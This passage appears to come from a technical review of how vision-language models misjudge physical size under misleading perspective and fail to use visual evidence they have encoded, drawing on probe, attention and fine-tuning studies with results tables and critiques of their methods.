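where S is the physical length, Z the distance and f a constant of the camera. Suppose f is 500 pixels. A painting 60 cm wide at a distance of 1.5 metres is then 200 pixels wide in the picture, and one 80 cm wide at 4 metres is 100 pixels wide. The researchers measure how misleading a view is by the ratio

$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{smaller object}}}{\ell_{\text{larger object}}}$$

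which is 2 here. Any value above 1 means that the physically smaller object looks larger. In other pairs the two objects are physically identical, and the correct answer is that they are the same size.

The next table shows the results for eight models. The last three columns show how often each model answered correctly, answered as the picture suggests, or chose "Cannot determine" on 627 questions about misleading views. Guessing would give 25% in every column.

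| Model | Correct, reference view | Correct, misleading view | Follows the picture | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.9% | 3.8% | 65.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 65.7% | 22.8% | 55.2% | 16.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.8% | 29.0% | 65.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 15.0% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.8% | 26.6% | 63.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.7% | 15.6% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67.4% | 32.5% | 57.7% | 4.8% |
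| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 65.9% | 22.6% | 68.4% | 6.2% |

The models judged objects by how they appeared in the picture more often as the view became more misleading. The same thing happened with photographs of real rooms. The researchers showed GPT-5-mini 35 pairs of objects, each from two viewpoints. On 30 pairs its two answers contradicted each other, and each time it favoured the object that looked larger. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so the test doesn't require measuring the objects.

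To find out what happens inside a model, the researchers probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of wall-mounted objects of unequal size. They averaged the tokens over the left object and over the right one, which gives two vectors f_L and f_R, and fitted a linear probe to

$$[\,f_L;\; f_R;\; f_L - f_R\,]$$

The third part gives a linear probe nothing new, because

$$w_1 \cdot f_L + w_2 \cdot f_R + w_3 \cdot (f_L - f_R) = (w_1 + w_3)\cdot f_L + (w_2 - w_3)\cdot f_R.$$

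It can only affect how the penalty on large weights shapes the fit.

One linear probe predicted which object looks larger in the picture, and another predicted which object is physically larger. In 198 of the 270 misleading views, these two labels are opposites, so the second probe could do well by detecting which object looks larger and choosing the other. Training on a set in which the labels were uncorrelated prevented this. A linear probe could then easily read which object looks larger from both the vision encoder and the language model. Accuracy on which object is physically larger stayed close to chance, which is about 53% for always giving the more common answer.

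The encoder may still contain the information the comparison requires. Solving the formula for S gives S = ℓZ/f, so physical size depends on the product of pixel length and distance. In the example, the model has to compare 200 × 1.5 = 300 with 100 × 4 = 400. If the tokens contain the pixel lengths and distances separately, a linear probe can at best approximate these products. Sanghavi's probes could read distance from a supervised ViT, so a vision encoder may well contain both quantities. A nonlinear probe for physical size, or a linear probe for distance, would help settle this. Having people judge the same views would also help, because some of the pictures may not contain enough information.

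Another experiment suggests that missing distance information is not the only problem, because Gemini-2.5-Flash seems unable to make good use of distances even when it receives them. On 209 misleading views, it was right 25% of the time. Telling it how far away each object was mostly made it answer "unsure". A depth map, which shows distance as colour, raised its accuracy to 33% but also raised the share of answers that followed the picture from 57% to 65%. Adding the reference view worked best, with 51% correct. The result may not carry over to Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

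The researchers also measured attention density in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the first token of the answer to the image tokens. They averaged over the heads of each layer and left out tokens that attract attention regardless of content. They divided the density on the object that looks larger in the image by the density on the object that is actually larger. For the 117 answers that matched apparent size, the ratio was 1.84 in the middle layers and 1.54 in the later ones. For the 13 correct answers, it was 0.99 in the later layers.

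The size of the objects in the picture does not explain this bias, since density tends to be higher for smaller regions. But the favoured object is also closer to the camera, and the model may attend to it for that reason, without using its size. There are also only thirteen correct answers, and *Seeing Isn't Knowing* describes the link between attention and answers as only a correlation.

### What fine-tuning changed

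The researchers then trained small additions to the language model's weights and left the vision encoder unchanged. The table compares the model's results before and after training, using rooms that were not in the training data.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, reference view | 15.9% | 79.4% |
| Correct, misleading view | 3.4% | 13.8% |
| Follows the picture, misleading view | 58.6% | 0.0% |
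| Declines, misleading view | 37.9% | 86.2% |

On misleading views, the errors disappeared mostly because the model now declined to answer. These percentages are all multiples of 1/29, so the test may have included as few as 29 misleading views, in which case the 13.8% would be four answers.

Accuracy on reference views rose from 15.9% to 79.4% with the same encoder, so the encoder's output already contained enough information to compare sizes in these views. The untrained model failed there because it didn't use that information. This also complicates the internal analysis. The researchers probed a model that did worse than chance even when the view was not misleading, so its errors on misleading views can't all be due to perspective.

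### Wrong answers about things the model has encoded

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Stephanie Fu and colleagues found that readouts taken directly from a vision encoder outperform the full vision-language model on tasks that depend on seeing, according to Zhang, whose *Seen but Unsaid* builds on their work. Fu and colleagues attributed the difference to how the language model uses visual information.

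In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many errors have this cause. They call an error a representation failure if the model has not encoded the evidence for the correct answer, and a utilization failure if it has encoded the evidence but not used it successfully. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of one object in a photograph, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" Their data set had 6,074 photographs.

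Their probe, VELens, takes the language model's last step, which scores every word in the vocabulary, and applies it to the image tokens at every layer. If the correct answer is "yellow", VELens calculates the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow" and averages this share over the object's tokens. A logistic regression then uses the averages from all layers to predict whether the model has encoded that the object is yellow. A second probe predicts whether the model can locate the object. Its best version uses the attention from the object's name in the question to the object's region. Together the two probes reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

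The probes found both kinds of evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound for μ, the true share of utilization failures:

$$\mu \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after adding noise} \mid \text{error})}$$

The noise covers only the object and is weak enough that people can still tell the correct answer. For LLaVA, the numerator is 15.6% and the published bound is 77.5%, which implies a denominator of about 69% (1 − 15.6/69.3 = 0.775). Qwen's bound is 61.0%.

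The bound assumes that when the evidence is truly absent, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does on the noisy images. Nobody can check this directly, and it might be false. If a model recognizes a banana but does not encode its colour, the word "yellow" may still rank high because bananas are usually yellow. Noise removes that clue because it also obscures the banana. But a weaker assumption is enough for the main conclusion. By the same formula, at least half of LLaVA's errors are utilization failures if the probe finds nothing in at least 31% of the cases where evidence is truly absent. For Qwen the required share is 60%, so its result is less secure.

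Another problem is that the researchers merged the data set's many colour names into 11 labels, which put "off white" under gray and "beige" under white. A model that calls an off-white wall white is therefore marked wrong. Because the probe learned from the same labels, it may find "gray" in the model's tokens, and the error then counts as a utilization failure. It is unclear how many errors are of this kind.

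If the evidence is present but unused, directing the model's attention to the object should help. Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the attention from the text to the object's region by about 7.4 in every layer and head, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it made about 5% of the correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate for errors with evidence supports their distinction between the two kinds of error. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so a lack of attention to the object can't fully explain them. A useful control would be to raise attention to another region of the same size.

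None of these questions requires a comparison. Veikherman and colleagues point out that detecting evidence about each car separately would not be enough to answer "Which car is larger?", and that their method would need new probes that take in several regions at once. The 84.4% and 70.0% therefore don't measure the share of comparison errors that come from unused information.

### Blocking the attention between two images

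Zhang's experiments do involve a comparison. One image contains a marked reference, and the other contains four candidates, A to D, one of which matches it. The match can be an exact copy of the marked shape, the same physical point in another photograph of the scene, or the corresponding point on a different object, such as the left ear of another cat. In the exact-copy version, both images contain the same four shapes, so a model can find the answer only by comparing the candidates with the marked shape.

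Information from the two images can combine only in the language model, where tokens of the second image can attend to those of the first. If the comparison depends on this attention, blocking it should lower accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing. Zhang blocked it in the heads that carry the comparison between images, 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B. On 1,000 questions about copied squiggles, accuracy fell by 15.2 points to about 26% in Qwen3-VL-8B, and by 24.2 points to about 27% in InternVL3.5-8B. Blocking random sets of heads in the same layers lowered accuracy less, as did blocking the chosen heads' attention within the second image.

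Blocking also removes part of what each token normally receives, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it pushed the length of the model's vectors out of the normal range on 53% of the questions. In a run with 500 questions, accuracy fell by 17.4 points overall but by only 3.1 points on those that stayed within the range, so most of the drop in Qwen3-VL-8B could come from this disturbance. Spreading the same heads' attention evenly over the first image kept about 95% of the squiggle questions within the range, and accuracy on them still fell by 18 points.

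### A result that arrives and one that does not

On copied squiggles, a probe at the answer position of Qwen3-VL-8B reaches 64% accuracy, while the model's own answers reach 41%. A bias toward certain answer letters explains little of this gap. Zhang trained a classifier on the model's scores for the four letters, which corrects for any such bias, and the probe was still 21.3 points more accurate than the corrected answers.

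As another explanation, Haz Sameen Shahgir and colleagues argued in 2026 that this gap is widest for things without names. But Zhang found almost the same gap for nameable outlines as for squiggles. Qwen3-VL-8B could name the marked outline, and when given a name it always found the right letter. Based on its accuracy on the two steps, it should have answered about 82% of the combined questions correctly, but it answered only 63% correctly.

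Removing or amplifying the decoded result barely affects accuracy, so Zhang concludes that the model does not use it to produce the answer. This conclusion depends on whether changes at that layer can affect the answer. To check this, Zhang added the direction that directly favours a letter the model had not chosen, at eight times the natural scale. On squiggles, this switched the answer to that letter only 2.8% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B and 3.8% in InternVL3.5-8B, while random directions did so at most 0.4% of the time. Changes at this layer can therefore affect the answer, but only slightly, so the null result is weaker evidence for Zhang's conclusion than it seems.

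When models match corresponding points on different objects, the answer position doesn't seem to contain information that they fail to use. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 43.8% of the time, and a probe at the answer position was right 43.3% of the time. But a readout from the image tokens was 16.3 points more accurate than that probe. The gap was 25.9 points in InternVL3.5-8B and 14.3 points in Gemma-3-12B.

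Unlike the model, this readout receives the exact locations of the reference and the candidates. It also makes the comparison itself, for example by measuring how similar their tokens are. It therefore shows that the image tokens contain the information needed for the comparison, but not that the model has made the comparison. With copied shapes, the same kind of readout is almost perfect on the encoder's output because the copies are identical pixel for pixel.

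The 32 and 16 heads contribute little to this harder kind of matching. Blocking them, or spreading their attention evenly, lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. To test whether the model could use these heads for the comparison, Zhang used 2,000 questions to train only their query and key matrices, which determine what the heads attend to.

| Trained part | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
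| None | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| The chosen heads | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% |
| All layers, with a similar number of trained weights | 79.2% | 72.8% |

The vision encoders did not change, so their output must already have contained enough information for these higher scores. The untrained models lost that information later, in the language model. But the selected heads gave scores only 3.6 and 2.1 points higher than random heads did.

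The models that Zhang trained in all layers give better evidence for the role of the chosen heads. Copying only these heads' attention from a trained model into the untrained one recovered 35 to 51% of the gain in Qwen3-VL-8B and 21 to 30% in InternVL3.5-8B, while copying random heads' attention recovered at most 7%. Training that could change any layer therefore changed what these heads attend to, along with other things.

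### Probes on averaged attention maps

Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, a class project at ETH Zurich, used a weaker kind of evidence. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B about simple pictures of two to five coloured shapes, some of them connected by arrows, and trained linear probes on the model's attention maps to predict the answers. Their table gives the accuracy of the model's own multiple-choice answers, both for the original pictures and for versions redrawn without one shape or relation. They show the probes' results separately, as curves.

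| Question | Model's answers | One element removed | Probe on attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many shapes are there? | 96.7% | 74.1% | High |
| Which objects are connected? | 51.2% | 50.3% | Fairly high |
| Which way does the arrow point? | 92.1% | 76.4% | Close to chance |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 61.8% | 64.5% | Weak |

In the two rows about arrows, the probe seems to find connections that the model often fails to report, while the model reports directions that the probe can't find. The model must represent direction somewhere, because it answers 92.1% of the questions about direction correctly, and someone who saw only the question could do little better than guess between the two objects it names. The probe probably failed to find direction because it was applied in the wrong place.

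A head that attends to an arrow covers the same patches whichever way the arrow points, but the values it copies may contain the direction. Geetha and colleagues also averaged the attention maps over five steps and all 32 heads of a layer, so a head that attends only to the arrow's tip would barely affect the average. An arrow that attracts attention could still show up in the average, which would explain why the probe can detect whether objects are connected.

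We also can't learn much about the inside of the model from the redrawn pictures, because they change its input and not its activations. Geetha and colleagues take the slight improvement on relative position as a sign that the model relies on statistical regularities instead of the image. But when the removed relation is only positional, there is no arrow to leave out, and the picture may not change. When the question doesn't ask about the removed shape, the correct answer stays the same. In both cases, we would expect steady accuracy even from a model that uses the picture.

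### Why the diagnoses differ

| Study | Task | What the probe reads | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing Isn't Knowing* | Physical size of two objects | Average vector of each object | Physical size barely decodable |
| Veikherman and colleagues | Colour, material or shape of one object | Rank of the correct word in the image tokens | Mostly encoded but unused |
| Zhang, exact copies | Matching shapes across images | Vector at the answer position | Arrives but has no effect |
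| Zhang, different objects | Matching parts across images | Image regions | Lost in the language model |
| Geetha and colleagues | Arrows and positions | Averaged attention maps | Undetermined |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears in both of the first two rows, with opposite diagnoses. Both can be correct, because a network can encode colour without encoding physical size. A car's colour is visible in almost any of its patches and has a common word, which is what VELens looks for. Physical size can't be seen in any one patch, so the model has to compute it from pixel length and distance.

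The probes also tend to err in different directions. A linear probe can miss physical size even when the information needed to compute it is present, which makes that information look absent. VELens is trained on the data set's labels, and Zhang's readout from image regions is given locations that the model has to find itself. Both can therefore succeed where the model, without this help, fails, and this makes information look unused. Some of the difference between the first two rows may come from these errors rather than from the tasks.

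Model size also matters. Zhang's gap for exact copies was smaller in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL than in the 8-billion-parameter version, and the larger model correctly answered nearly all the questions about nameable outlines. The proportions found in models of this size may not hold for much larger ones.

For a comparison, "not encoded" and "encoded but unused" also leave out the possibility that a model may encode both objects well but never relate them. This is a utilization failure if we ask whether the evidence about each object is present, but a representation failure if we ask whether the relation is. Zhang's results for corresponding points on different objects fit this description, and the misleading views of SpatialUncertain might too, if the encoder contains both pixel length and distance.
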